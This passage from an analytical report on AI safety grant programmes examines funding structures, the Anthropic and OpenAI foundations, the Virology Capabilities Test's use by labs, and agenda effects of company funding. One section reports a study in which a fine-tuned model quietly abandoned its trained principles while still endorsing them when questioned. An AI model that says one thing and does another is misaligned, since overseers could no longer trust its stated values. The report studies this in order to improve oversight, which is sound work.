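A single grant of one or two years suits work with a clear end, such as building a dataset or testing a method on a larger model. It is a poor fit for a doctorate, which usually takes three or four years in Britain and five or more in the United States. If a student costs $80,000 a year, a five-year doctorate costs $400,000. A two-year grant covers $160,000 of that, and the supervisor must raise the other $240,000 elsewhere or not admit the student.

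Supervisors can get around this by using the grant for a student who is already halfway through, or by having the department promise teaching work for the later years. OpenAI's one-year student fellowship would have suited someone finishing a thesis. But these arrangements favour people already at universities with money to spare, and do little to attract students who would otherwise have started a doctorate in another subject.

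Short grants also make it hard to hire staff. A nonprofit that wins a 12-month grant and needs four months to recruit can offer a new researcher only eight months of work. She will probably start looking for her next job halfway through, and an AI company can offer her a permanent one at a higher salary. The nonprofit may lose her just as she has learned enough to be useful.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call addressed the problem more directly by offering start-up packages to new academics setting up laboratories and general support to existing research organisations. Neither requires recipients to present continuing work as a project with an end date. A company could also offer longer support without spending more in total. Four five-year grants of $1 million each would cost the same as eight two-year grants of $500,000 each, and would let each winner take on doctoral students from the start.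 However, fewer people would win, and a bad choice would tie up the money for longer.

### The foundations and Anthropic's shares

Resolution expects "an enormous influx of philanthropic capital" from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. Its announcement gives no figures for either.

Money from the OpenAI Foundation's largest competition for community groups should not be counted in a total for AI safety research. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), published on 1 October, lists 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million, after an initial fund of the same size in 2025. They include legal-aid offices, a jazz workshop in Nashville and local newspapers. The grants are unrestricted gifts, and the fund's priorities are community services, the arts and journalism. The average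 grant is about $307,000, more than four times the average cash award in OpenAI's policy round.

Anthropic's plan could be far larger. In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), the company commits 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, the company has not disclosed the baseline, how it will calculate the milestones, who will be eligible for money or when the fund will pay any out. Doubling the baseline value would let the board add 4% if each 50% rise is measured from the original baseline, but only 2% if each is measured from the previous milestone.

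At the $965 billion valuation that 2 News reported, 5% of Anthropic would be worth about $48 billion. Because this is in shares rather than cash, the fund would have to sell them, borrow against them or give them away, and their price could fall first. The fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so Anthropic will control the shares until the fund pays something out.

Safety research may get little of Anthropic's new fund. Anthropic says it keeps safety and interpretability research inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund is for other kinds of giving, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, perhaps workers who lose their jobs to AI. Grants to outside safety researchers would fit under the first kind, but Anthropic hasn't promised any.

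Anthropic's founders and staff are a more likely source. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that about half of the employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they donate. Together with the new fund, these commitments cover roughly 20% of the company. Anthropic could go public as early as November 2026, which would make it much easier for staff to turn their pledges into cash. Like Musk's donations in 2015, these would not be company grants, but the donors' wealth would still depend on an AI company's share price.

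A small fraction of this money could change the scale of the field. If Anthropic's fund sold 0.1% of its initial stake every year and spent the proceeds on outside safety research, it would provide about $48 million a year, twice the yearly average of all the rounds in the table.

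## What the grants have added

Judging what a grant added takes separate evidence about output, use and additionality, because a grant can fund a good paper that nobody uses or a widely used paper that the researcher would have written anyway. Output is what the project produced, such as a paper, a benchmark or a piece of software. Use is what other people did with it. Additionality is the research that would not have happened without the grant.

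A list of funded papers measures only output. Such lists are easy to compile because researchers usually name their funders in the acknowledgements. By 2017, the Future of Life Institute had counted 43 papers from its 2015 grant round. That count shows that the grantees were productive, but not whether anyone built a safer system because of the papers, or how many of them the same people would have published with other funding.

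### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has the clearest record of use among projects funded in the rounds since 2023. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built it with support from the AI Safety Fund. The test measures how well an AI model can help someone whose virology experiment has gone wrong.

Most biology benchmarks test textbook facts. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that laboratory work depends more on tacit knowledge, which people pick up from colleagues and their own failures. A question in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) therefore describes an experiment, often with a photograph or microscope image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

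SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience; the average was nearly six years. It found many of them at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting, where it was easier to explain the project than in a cold email. In all, 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with web access and threw out those they could answer. It kept 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. It also left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

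Virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions SecureBio chose to match the methods they said they knew best. The leading models of early 2025 scored much higher.

| Test-taker | Score | Share of virologists it beat on matched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, on their own specialities | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
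| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | 94% |

The low human score is surprising for a test that virologists wrote. Strict marking may partly explain it, since in the multiple-response version of SecureBio's tests an answer counts only if it includes every correct option. The answer key also records what a few experts agreed on, and individual virologists were worse at guessing that consensus than SecureBio had expected. Models are trained on an enormous amount of virologists' writing, and SecureBio thinks they reproduce the wisdom of the crowd. If so, a group of virologists who can talk to each other would be a fairer comparison. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how such a group performs.

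Models had already overtaken experts when SecureBio expected them to still be catching up. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first to beat the median virologist, more than a year before there was a test that could show it. Justen (2025) traced the same rise in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, running 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 ten times each on eight benchmarks. The best score on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) more than quadrupled over that period.

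#### Newer models

Scores have kept rising, though the later ones are harder to compare. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*, a page on a site that tracks benchmark results, gives a score of 61% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking. It lists no other model, so it is little help in comparing Grok with its rivals. In 2026 SecureBio tested an unreleased model that scored higher on the VCT than any other it had tested. SecureBio has also opened a public dashboard covering nine model companies and more than three years of results, and reports that frontier models on it have passed the human-expert baselines.

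The test has also changed. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the full set at 279 questions, 43 fewer than in the original, and gives an expert average of 21.1% on the text-only part. Scores on the smaller set, or on the text-only questions, can't be compared directly with o3's 43.8%. SecureBio had already noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the answer key. As models improve, more of their remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the key, and the test will become less useful for distinguishing the best models.

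#### Who uses it

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for biological risk. The VCT was among the three benchmarks that appeared most often, and all three companies now use it routinely. Benchmarks of this kind made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Reflection AI used the VCT's text-only questions to test Beam, its first open-weight model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the dataset is available to regulators, academic researchers and companies' safety teams.

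This is better evidence than a citation count, because a company that runs the test has spent time on it and published a result that may embarrass it. But it doesn't show that the product is safer, since a developer can report a high score and release the model unchanged. The most convincing evidence would be a company that added a safeguard or delayed a release because of its VCT result, and said so publicly.

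A high score also does not prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. The VCT covers standard methods that virologists use every day in legitimate work, and SecureBio states explicitly that the test does not measure hazard as such. It measures the quality of a model's advice, but a novice with perfect advice may still contaminate every sample. To test whether the advice makes a difference in practice, the Forum has funded a separate laboratory study together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit concerned with pandemics. The plan was to have novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, half of them with a leading AI model and half with only the internet, and to compare their success. An independent board of biosafety and national-security experts would review the results before deciding whether and when to release them.

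#### Did the VCT need the grant?

The timing is consistent with the grant having made a difference. The fund announced its first awards in April 2024, and SecureBio recruited many of its question-writers at a virology meeting that June. Paying dozens of virologists to write and review questions is expensive, and few other funders would have been looking to support such work.

But other organisations were also involved. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the report on the test as a joint publication with the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy paid for the group study. The companies behind the fund also needed a good virology test for their own models. Without the fund, one of them might have hired SecureBio to build one and kept the questions from other developers, academics and regulators. If so, the grant's main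 contribution may have been a test that everyone could use. Neither the Forum nor SecureBio has published the size of the grant or of SecureBio's other income, figures that would help to show how much difference the grant made.

### Other funded work

Nemesys Insights used its first AI Safety Fund grant to build a similar resource for bacteria. Its framework divides the making of a biological weapon into stages, with questions for each, so that a developer can see at which stage a model helps most. The finished version has about 1,000 prompts. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum was holding back the dataset and related papers until experts had checked them for dangerous information. The delay is sensible, but it means the benchmark existed well before anyone outside could use it. Counting publications can therefore undervalue biosecurity research, where the most careful projects may publish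 the least.

The Frontier Model Forum has not yet announced any results from the fund's 11 second-round winners. Some of the groups have surely published since, but they have many projects and several funders, so readers can connect a paper to a particular grant only if the paper acknowledges it.

An acknowledgement does not show that a paper depended on the grant it credits. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, one of the few papers known to credit a Superalignment Fast Grant, appeared in July 2024, only seven months after OpenAI opened the programme. Nine of its authors acknowledge financial support, from 11 sources between them, and the one with OpenAI's grant also had money from Stanford. The paper surveys the technical problems that governments and others face in overseeing AI, such as how to check what a developer has trained, and reports no experiments. It lists unanswered questions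 that can help researchers choose a project, but that influence is difficult to trace.

### A first result from the Alignment Project

Most of the Alignment Project's research is still under way, but at least one paper is out. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Most of the team works at Arcadia Impact, a research organisation, and one member is at Resolution.

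The paper tests alignment midtraining, a popular idea for how to give models good values. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text and then fine-tune it with examples of how to behave. They can't provide an example for every situation, so some add a stage in between, in which they train the model on many documents about the principles it should follow. They hope it will learn the principles and apply them in situations the examples don't cover.

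Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter, a set of rules that shares work fairly among qualified crews and does not mention cost, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both groups on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show which principle mattered. Finally, they gave the models cases in which the two principles conflicted.

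At first midtraining worked as hoped. After training on 190 million tokens (words and pieces of words) about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study, chose the charter's crew 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed so that the clerk clearly preferred the cheaper crew. This time the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still recited and endorsed the charter's rules about as often as before, so a developer who relied on interviewing it would have missed the change.

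The team also tested rules that were covered in the midtraining documents but absent from the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. The improvement shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the rules from the documents and left only descriptions. This matters because the method is meant to cover behaviour that nobody can demonstrate. In a separate experiment with an invented version of the Python programming language, fine-tuning made the models worse at following rules that the fine-tuning examples left out.

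Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining helps when the later training is already good but does not reliably make up for weak later training. They tested only a few model families, ran most conditions once and used a simple artificial task. Companies may also have better training recipes than the published ones the researchers copied. The result is still useful because it identifies conditions under which a method that developers are investing in can fail with few visible signs.

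The paper is too recent to have had much influence, and it is uncertain how much the grant added, since Coefficient Giving also funded the work and might have paid for all of it. Companies were also studying the same question. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic that found lasting benefits from midtraining, and a March 2026 study at OpenAI in which the effects tended to disappear after the model had been trained to reason. Part of the negative result had therefore already been published by OpenAI, one of the Alignment Project's funders. The grantees added a controlled test on models that anyone can download, varied the amount of midtraining up to a billion tokens, and documented their method for others to check.

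### What happens to researchers who lose

Grant winners usually publish more than losers, but they were often better researchers to begin with. In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) separated the effect of the grant from this difference using applications to the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. Reviewers scored each proposal, and the institutes funded the best-scoring ones until the money ran out. Researchers just above and just below the funding cutoff are much alike, and a slightly different panel could have reversed their places. If those just above it later publish more, the grant is the likely reason.

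The line was not perfectly sharp, because officials sometimes funded a proposal below it or passed over one above it. Jacob and Lefgren therefore compared everyone near the line by score and adjusted for how much difference the line made:

effect of a grant = difference in papers across the line ÷ difference in the chance of funding across the line.

For example, if researchers just above the line published an average of half a paper more than those just below it, and were 50 percentage points more likely to have a grant, each grant would account for one extra paper.

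Jacob and Lefgren found that a government health grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They attribute the small effect to unsuccessful applicants finding other money. Universities, foundations and other agencies also fund health research, and a capable scientist turned down by one will try the next.

The finding applies to applicants near the line, so it doesn't show that the best proposals would have survived without a grant. It concerns established scientists, but in a companion study the same economists found that an NIH postdoctoral fellowship also led to about one additional paper in five years, a rise of about 20% for people at that stage. If AI safety is similar, a grant makes the most difference to someone with no other funder. An established group such as Apollo Research can approach several philanthropies,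 while an economist with her first idea about alignment may know of only one open call.

### Asking the winners

An easier method is to ask recipients what they would have done without the money. The privately funded Covid-19 Fast Grants programme, which is unrelated to OpenAI's programme of the same name, began in April 2020 and gave scientists money for pandemic research within days of their applying. Its founders, Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu, reported a survey of recipients in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021). Of those who replied, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months.

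Taken at face value, a figure like this turns the price of a grant into the price of an additional project:

cost per additional project = average grant ÷ share of projects that needed it.

If 64% of the Alignment Project's awards funded work that would not otherwise have happened, each additional project cost about £700,000 (£450,000 ÷ 0.64). If the share were 20%, the cost would be £2.25 million.

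But there are good reasons to distrust the 64%. Recipients may have called the grant indispensable out of gratitude or because they wanted another one. Those who felt that it had made little difference may not have replied. Even honest scientists have to guess whether they would have found other money, because they never had to look for it. The pandemic was also an unusual time, when a three-month delay could make a study pointless and ordinary funders were slow to respond.

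The 64% and Jacob and Lefgren's 7% could both be true of the same grants. A virologist who is refused money for a Covid study might drop it and publish just as many papers about something else. For a funder that wants more research on a particular problem, the loss of that study matters more than the virologist's total output. Counting all of a grantee's papers would therefore tend to understate what an AI safety grant added, because a paper on image recognition would count as much as one on deceptive models.

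### The price of changing subject

It therefore matters how easily money can persuade researchers to change topics. Myers (2020) estimated this in *The Elasticity of Science*, again with data from the National Institutes of Health. Alongside its ordinary grants, the agency issues calls for research on particular subjects. Myers compared the text of each call with that of scientists' earlier work to measure how similar they were, then looked at who applied. Scientists were much more likely to apply for calls similar to their existing work. Larger sums attracted scientists whose work was less similar, but even a slight change of topic took a great deal of extra money.

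A scientist who moves into AI safety has to read a new literature, leave half-finished papers behind and compete with people who have been in the field for years. Her students may have joined her to study her old subject. A two-year grant pays for the move but doesn't guarantee that she can stay.

Myers' result suggests that a funder trying to attract newcomers should expect to pay more for each project, or to get less from it at first. If a mathematician needs a year to learn enough about alignment to do something useful, a two-year grant pays for one year of research. If the funder judges her by her papers at the end of the grant, she will look like a worse choice than a specialist, even if she stays in the field for the next 20 years. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

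A funder can also reduce how much newcomers have to change their research. UK AISI planned to break alignment into well-defined problems that belong to existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, and to fund experts in those fields who were not yet working on alignment. A complexity theorist could then keep her methods and colleagues and change only the question she works on. This is probably the least expensive way to recruit such people. The risk is the relabelling discussed earlier, because the switch is easiest for researchers whose old projects already fit the call. Some recruits are therefore likely to have barely changed their work. A funder could check for this by comparing the winners' proposals with their earlier papers, as Myers did.

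### The 41 that missed out

The 41 teams that the UK AI Security Institute shortlisted but did not fund could be a starting point for a good comparison group for the 60 winners. Both groups passed the same first review and had the same help from a Research Sponsor, so comparing them would separate the effect of the award from the effect of that help.

A year or two later, the institute could ask the 41 unsuccessful teams whether they had carried out their projects anyway, and if so how late, on what scale and with whose money. Their answers would be much better evidence than the winners' answers, since the winners would have to imagine what they would have done without the grant. If 20 of the 41 had gone ahead in much the same form, that would suggest about half of the funded projects would have happened without the grant.

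With only 41 cases, the margin of error would be wide. If 20 went ahead, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 34% to 64%. The institute could tell whether nearly all or almost none of the grants were necessary, but it could learn little about anything in between.

A comparison of research output would be far weaker. Suppose that teams publish four relevant papers each on average, with a standard deviation of three. With 60 winners and 41 losers, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be

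3 × √(1/60 + 1/41) ≈ 0.6 papers.

A study usually has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 1.7 papers, or over 40%. An effect of 7%, like the one Jacob and Lefgren found, would be too small to detect with a sample this size. Detecting it would take about 1,800 teams in each group, and the whole field may not have that many.

The two groups also differ in quality, because the panel presumably preferred the 60 projects it funded. Jacob and Lefgren dealt with this problem by comparing only applicants near the funding cutoff. Late money from OpenAI, enough for about 12 average grants, made the position of that cutoff partly a matter of luck. If the fund worked down a ranked list, the last 12 projects funded could be compared with the first 12 refused. But with so few projects, the estimate would be imprecise. If six of the 12 refused projects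 went ahead anyway, the true share of such projects that would go ahead without a grant could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

Restricted money also complicates the comparison. Part of the fund was only for research in Canada, so a Canadian team may have won with a lower score than a British team that lost. The institute could allow for this if it had kept the scores and recorded which funder paid for which project. More rounds would be the best solution to the small numbers, but a second round in 2026 is unlikely.

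### Evaluations by the funders

None of the funders appears to have published an evaluation of its grants. The Frontier Model Forum lists four announcements about the AI Safety Fund from 2024 and 2025, all about awards, finished projects or new calls. OpenAI has not published an account of what the Superalignment Fast Grants produced. Open Philanthropy's 2017 update on the 2015 programme is the closest to an evaluation of any round described here.

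It is too early to judge the Alignment Project's results, but now is a good time to collect the evidence. The 41 unsuccessful teams are easy to find now and can still remember what they did after the rejection. UK AISI could send them four or five questions this winter and write to them again in two years.

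## Whose questions get funded

A grant round can add good research on AI safety and still shift the field towards its funder's interests. The agenda effect is a funder's influence on which questions researchers study, rather than on what they conclude. Every project in a round may be honest and competent even if nobody applied to study the question that matters most to the public.

### Topics in the calls

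OpenAI's 2023 call for its Superalignment Fast Grants stayed close to the company's own research. It prioritized three topics that OpenAI's superalignment team was also working on. Weak-to-strong generalization is about how a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, as a superhuman system would have to learn from people. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, perhaps in enough detail to build a lie detector. Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems. The team published its first paper on weak-to-strong generalization in the same month as the call, and two of the paper's lead authors, Collin Burns and Pavel Izmailov, are also listed as contributors to the call. OpenAI welcomed other ideas, but only for technical work on aligning superhuman systems.

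The team presumably chose the problems it considered most important, both for its own work and for outsiders', so the overlap doesn't prove self-interest. But the grants paid outsiders to follow one laboratory's approach, and OpenAI warned against that kind of concentration when it gave money to the Alignment Project in 2026.

The AI Safety Fund gave researchers a wider choice of risks to study but a narrower choice of models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the fund planned to support work on identifying serious risks, assessing ways to deal with them and adding safeguards, and it invited researchers to comment on this agenda. But every project had to study a deployed version of a state-of-the-art model. This rule focuses research on products that people already use, and the results may embarrass the companies that sell them. It also excludes research on a model before its release,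 when the findings could still change the decision to release it.

For the multi-agent safety call, three of the partners drew on their own papers. ARIA's paper proposes infrastructure that would let AI agents make secure contracts with each other without intermediaries. The Cooperative AI Foundation's paper covers what can go wrong when many agents interact, including collusion and conflict. A company that sells agents would benefit from both kinds of research, because customers won't trust an agent that other agents can cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects market forces to solve some of these problems and wants the grants to cover the rest. If reviewers strictly reject proposals on problems the market would solve, the grants shouldn't fund work that Google DeepMind would do anyway.

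Thinking Machines Lab's topics fit its business most closely. Nearly all involve fine-tuning open-weight models, the service its credits pay for. For example, researchers might test whether training can make a model better at defending computers without making it much better at attacking them, or whether safeguards survive when someone retrains the model.

Some of these questions could have answers the company wouldn't like. Thinking Machines Lab welcomes "negative or impossibility results" on lasting safeguards. If no safeguard survives retraining, the case for releasing powerful open-weight models becomes weaker, because a developer can't recall them. The company also wants estimates of marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what was possible before. This measure can make developers look more responsible than they are. If each of five successive releases raises a novice's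 chance of completing some harmful task by two percentage points, every developer can report a small marginal risk, even though the chance has risen by ten points in total. The company's list also includes worst-case risk, which doesn't have this flaw.

The UK government wrote the Alignment Project's topics but also pointed applicants to companies' ideas. UK AISI asked how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. It accepted any project on these two questions and referred applicants who wanted more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Anthropic helps pay for the project, so applicants could find one funder's agenda through a government web page. The lists were only suggestions, and UK AISI warned applicants not to assume that the more detailed parts of its own agenda were more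 important.

### What the calls leave out

Critics of company-funded research would expect certain subjects to be missing, such as harm AI is already doing, the companies' own conduct, and whether anyone should build these systems at all. The table compares the announcements on these three subjects. A subject that a funder didn't name may still be eligible, because several funders accept other ideas.

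| Call | Harm from AI already in use | Companies' conduct | Whether to build or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Fast Grants | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| AI Safety Fund | Cybersecurity, synthetic content | Not named | Not named |
| Alignment Project | Only if it comes from misaligned systems | Not named | Not named |
| Multi-agent safety | Only as an early form of later risks | Not named | Not named |
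| Thinking Machines Lab | Misuse of open-weight models | Not named | Indirectly, through worst-case risk |
| OpenAI policy grants | Jobs and public services | Only OpenAI's policy proposals | Only if one of those proposals raises it |
| OpenAI teen grants | Effects on people aged 13 to 17 | Effects of products, including ChatGPT | Not named |

The first omission appears in some calls but not all. OpenAI's teen grants fund research on the kind of everyday harm that its Fast Grants left out. None of the announcements gives prominence to discrimination in hiring or lending, or to medical errors, although people already use AI in all three areas.

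The gap is much clearer for research on company conduct. No funder invited researchers to study whether AI companies keep their safety promises, how they decide to release a model, or how they treat employees who raise concerns. OpenAI's policy call came closest by asking people to challenge the company's proposals, but those proposals are about what governments should do. None of the 25 projects in the two complete lists of winners appears to focus mainly on how AI companies behave, though the Council on Strategic Risks will write about how to oversee these companies.

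One possible explanation is that most of these programmes are technical, and company conduct is a subject for lawyers, sociologists and journalists. But some questions about conduct are technical. A team could try to reproduce the safety results a developer published with a new model, or check whether the developer later weakened the model's safeguards without telling anyone. Both projects would use deployed models, so the AI Safety Fund could pay for them under its existing rules.

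Research on whether to build very capable AI is harder to fit into any of these calls. In announcing its Fast Grants, OpenAI treated superintelligence as likely enough to prepare for and the problem of controlling it as solvable. The multi-agent partners took the spread of AI agents as their starting point. Grantees might still produce evidence for stopping development. For example, if a mathematician funded by the Alignment Project proved that people can't reliably oversee a certain type of system, governments would have a strong reason to forbid it.

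A company that builds such systems has an obvious motive not to fund the case against them. But UK AISI, which doesn't sell AI, also left the question out. One reason may be that many alignment researchers believe somebody will build these systems whatever anyone recommends.

### How small effects add up

For a grant to pay for work on an awkward question, the question must fit the call, a researcher must choose to propose it, the proposal must win, and the team must get access to the models or data it needs. The chance of all this is

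chance it fits × chance of a proposal × chance of winning × chance of access,

where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

Suppose 100 researchers each have an idea for a study that might embarrass AI companies. If all the ideas fit the call, everyone applies, 8% win and every winner gets access, the round pays for eight workable studies. If instead only half the ideas fit, half of those researchers apply, 4% of applicants win and half the winners get access, the expected number falls to 0.5, or one study every two rounds.

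These figures are invented, but they show why a fair selection panel is only a partial safeguard. In the second case, 25 people applied and the funder chose one, where a neutral panel would have chosen two. A neutral panel would therefore have prevented only one of the losses, because no panel could have seen the others.

### Who frames the topic: Amazon and the NSF

A company can help frame research without choosing the winners, as a dispute from 2019 shows. The US government's National Science Foundation (NSF) had started a three-year programme on fairness in AI with Amazon, to which each planned to contribute about $10 million. In its call for proposals, NSF (2019) offered $750,000 to $1.25 million per project and promised that Amazon would neither take part in the review nor observe it. The company would see only totals, such as how many proposals fell into each rating category. After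 choosing the winners, NSF would send Amazon their names and budget requests so that the company could pay its share under separate agreements.

In *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, argued that companies must not keep "the power they have gained to frame research" on how their systems affect society. He wanted public funding for organisations that work on fair AI. He also wanted governments to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers, according to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019).

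NSF replied that its partnership protected the integrity of the research. It said that Amazon took no part in the selection and that it expected the projects to make their publications, data and software open. Amazon's researchers could advise a team only if the team agreed. NSF's reply addresses control over winners and results, but Benkler had complained about framing.

The wording of the call partly supports him. NSF wrote that the projects would enable "broadened acceptance of AI systems", an aim that fits badly with research showing that people are right to reject a system. It also expected the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science and required every project to include some computational innovation. A sociologist could join a study of how managers use hiring software but would have trouble leading it. NSF's computing directorate helped to run the programme and may have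 wanted these rules anyway, so Amazon may not be the reason for them. The call also covered methods for detecting bias in systems already in use, which a company trying to avoid criticism would have had reason to leave out.

The funded projects were more varied than Benkler might have feared. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* describes several of the 21 projects from the first two years. In one, researchers asked people what makes an algorithm fair when courts use it to decide bail. Respondents thought it slightly more important for racial groups to have equal rates of wrongful jailing than equal overall accuracy. Another team was testing a way for internet users to pool data on how an online AI system treats them, so that they could detect discrimination no single user would notice. People could use such a tool to audit Amazon. Amazon Science, the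 company's research site, lists another 13 projects from the final round.

Brookings saw no reason to think Amazon had compromised NSF's independence, though it discloses that both are among its donors. None of the grantees it contacted had concerns about the selection, but they had all benefited from it. Nobody appears to have asked researchers who read the call and decided not to apply.

For the Alignment Project, UK AISI wrote the topics itself but gave the project's funders the right to score applications. NSF let Amazon help frame the topics but kept it out of the scoring. Both programmes could have kept their funders out of both steps.

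### What companies study themselves

The topics that companies neglect in their own papers may also be ones they would neglect as funders. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 9,439 papers on generative AI that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. It also searches the titles and abstracts of the whole collection for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. It divides credit for joint papers by each institution's share of the authors.

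By this count, 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%) dealt with these subjects. The difference is small, and university researchers evidently neglect them too. The gap is wider on some topics, such as misinformation, on which universities published 53 papers and companies eight. Universities published about 2.3 times as many papers overall, so companies would have needed about 23 to match their share. Only 22 papers from either group dealt with behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and none of those covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

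A keyword search misses papers that use other terms. More importantly, Strauss and colleagues counted research by companies' own staff, so their evidence concerns industry's interests in general and doesn't directly cover grants. Companies may use grants to fund outside work on their internal priorities, as OpenAI did in 2023, or to fill gaps in their own research. OpenAI's teen grants could pay for some of the first work on attachment to chatbots, but the company won't name the winners until November.

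### Ideas that applicants keep to themselves

Researchers may avoid a question because they expect the funder to dislike it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) argues that academics who need company money will adjust their work to suit company views, even if nobody asks them to. A researcher and a funder may simply have different ideas of what counts as an ethical problem, and the researcher learns which idea attracts grants.

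To show how many academics are exposed to this pressure, they checked whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including OpenAI. Of the 149 professors with enough public information, 77 (52%) had. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had, and 32 had a financial tie if former jobs and funding received as a student also count.

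The first two figures are uncertain because some professors' funding is unknown. The share for the whole group would be 29% if none of those professors had received company money and 73% if all of them had. For professors who write on ethics, the range is 39% to 71%. The data also don't show that companies sought out ethicists in particular. Of the professors who worked on any kind of AI and had known funding, 48 of 83 (also 58%) had received company money.

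These numbers measure how common the ties are, not their effects. A small award from 20 years ago counts as much as a large current grant, and Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the questions that funded and unfunded professors chose. They say they can't prove any intention to influence academics. Their most direct evidence of pressure is a press report on leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" on some subjects. They suggest that companies might vet outside grants in the same way, but that is a guess based on how one company treated its employees.

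They also point out that Google has made the same argument. Google questioned a campaign group's published criticism of the company because Oracle, a competitor, funded the group.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) make the related argument that ties between industry and academia keep some things out of the research record. They focus on FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness in AI, and discuss a 2021 paper on the auditing of algorithms that screen job candidates. The argument's relevance to grant rounds depends on whether applicants respond to company money as conference organisers and authors do.

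Grantees have published results that companies might find uncomfortable. SecureBio, funded by the AI Safety Fund, showed that its funders' models could outscore expert virologists. Baines and colleagues, supported by the Alignment Project, found that a training method developers are investing in can fail with few visible signs. Developers can accept such criticism of models or methods fairly easily, since it helps their own safety staff and may even advertise how capable their models are. A study showing that a company had ignored its staff's warnings would bring the company no such benefit, and none of the funded work described so far is of that kind.

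Direct evidence of self-censorship in the grant rounds is therefore missing, but it would be easy to collect. After the awards, an administrator could survey applicants anonymously about what they would have proposed if offered the same money with no list of topics. If many named a subject that the call allowed but that they had thought unwise to propose, that would be good evidence of an agenda effect. Government funders should ask the same question, because a researcher who hopes for more grants from UK AISI also has a reason to avoid offending it.

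### Picking the winners

Some critics worry that funders reward people who already agree with them. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a press report that Eric Schmidt received advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. Most large donors take such advice, and it isn't evidence of a bad motive, but the example matters because Schmidt has helped pay for so many of the rounds.

As with applicants' ties to the donors, a list of winners can't show whether a funder avoided a subject, because few applicants may have proposed work on it. If 20 of the AI Safety Fund's roughly 100 applicants had wanted to study harm to ordinary users, a random draw of 11 winners would have included none of them only about 7% of the time. If five had, the figure would be about 55%. The Frontier Model Forum could resolve this by publishing the number of applications on each subject.

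### Access to models and data

A researcher with a grant, a good question and complete freedom to publish may still lack the resources to do the study. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control, and much less from scientific breakthroughs. Researchers who want to work on modern AI therefore depend on those companies. Whittaker thinks this puts critical researchers in a "treacherous position" and may deprive the public of knowledge about AI's harms.

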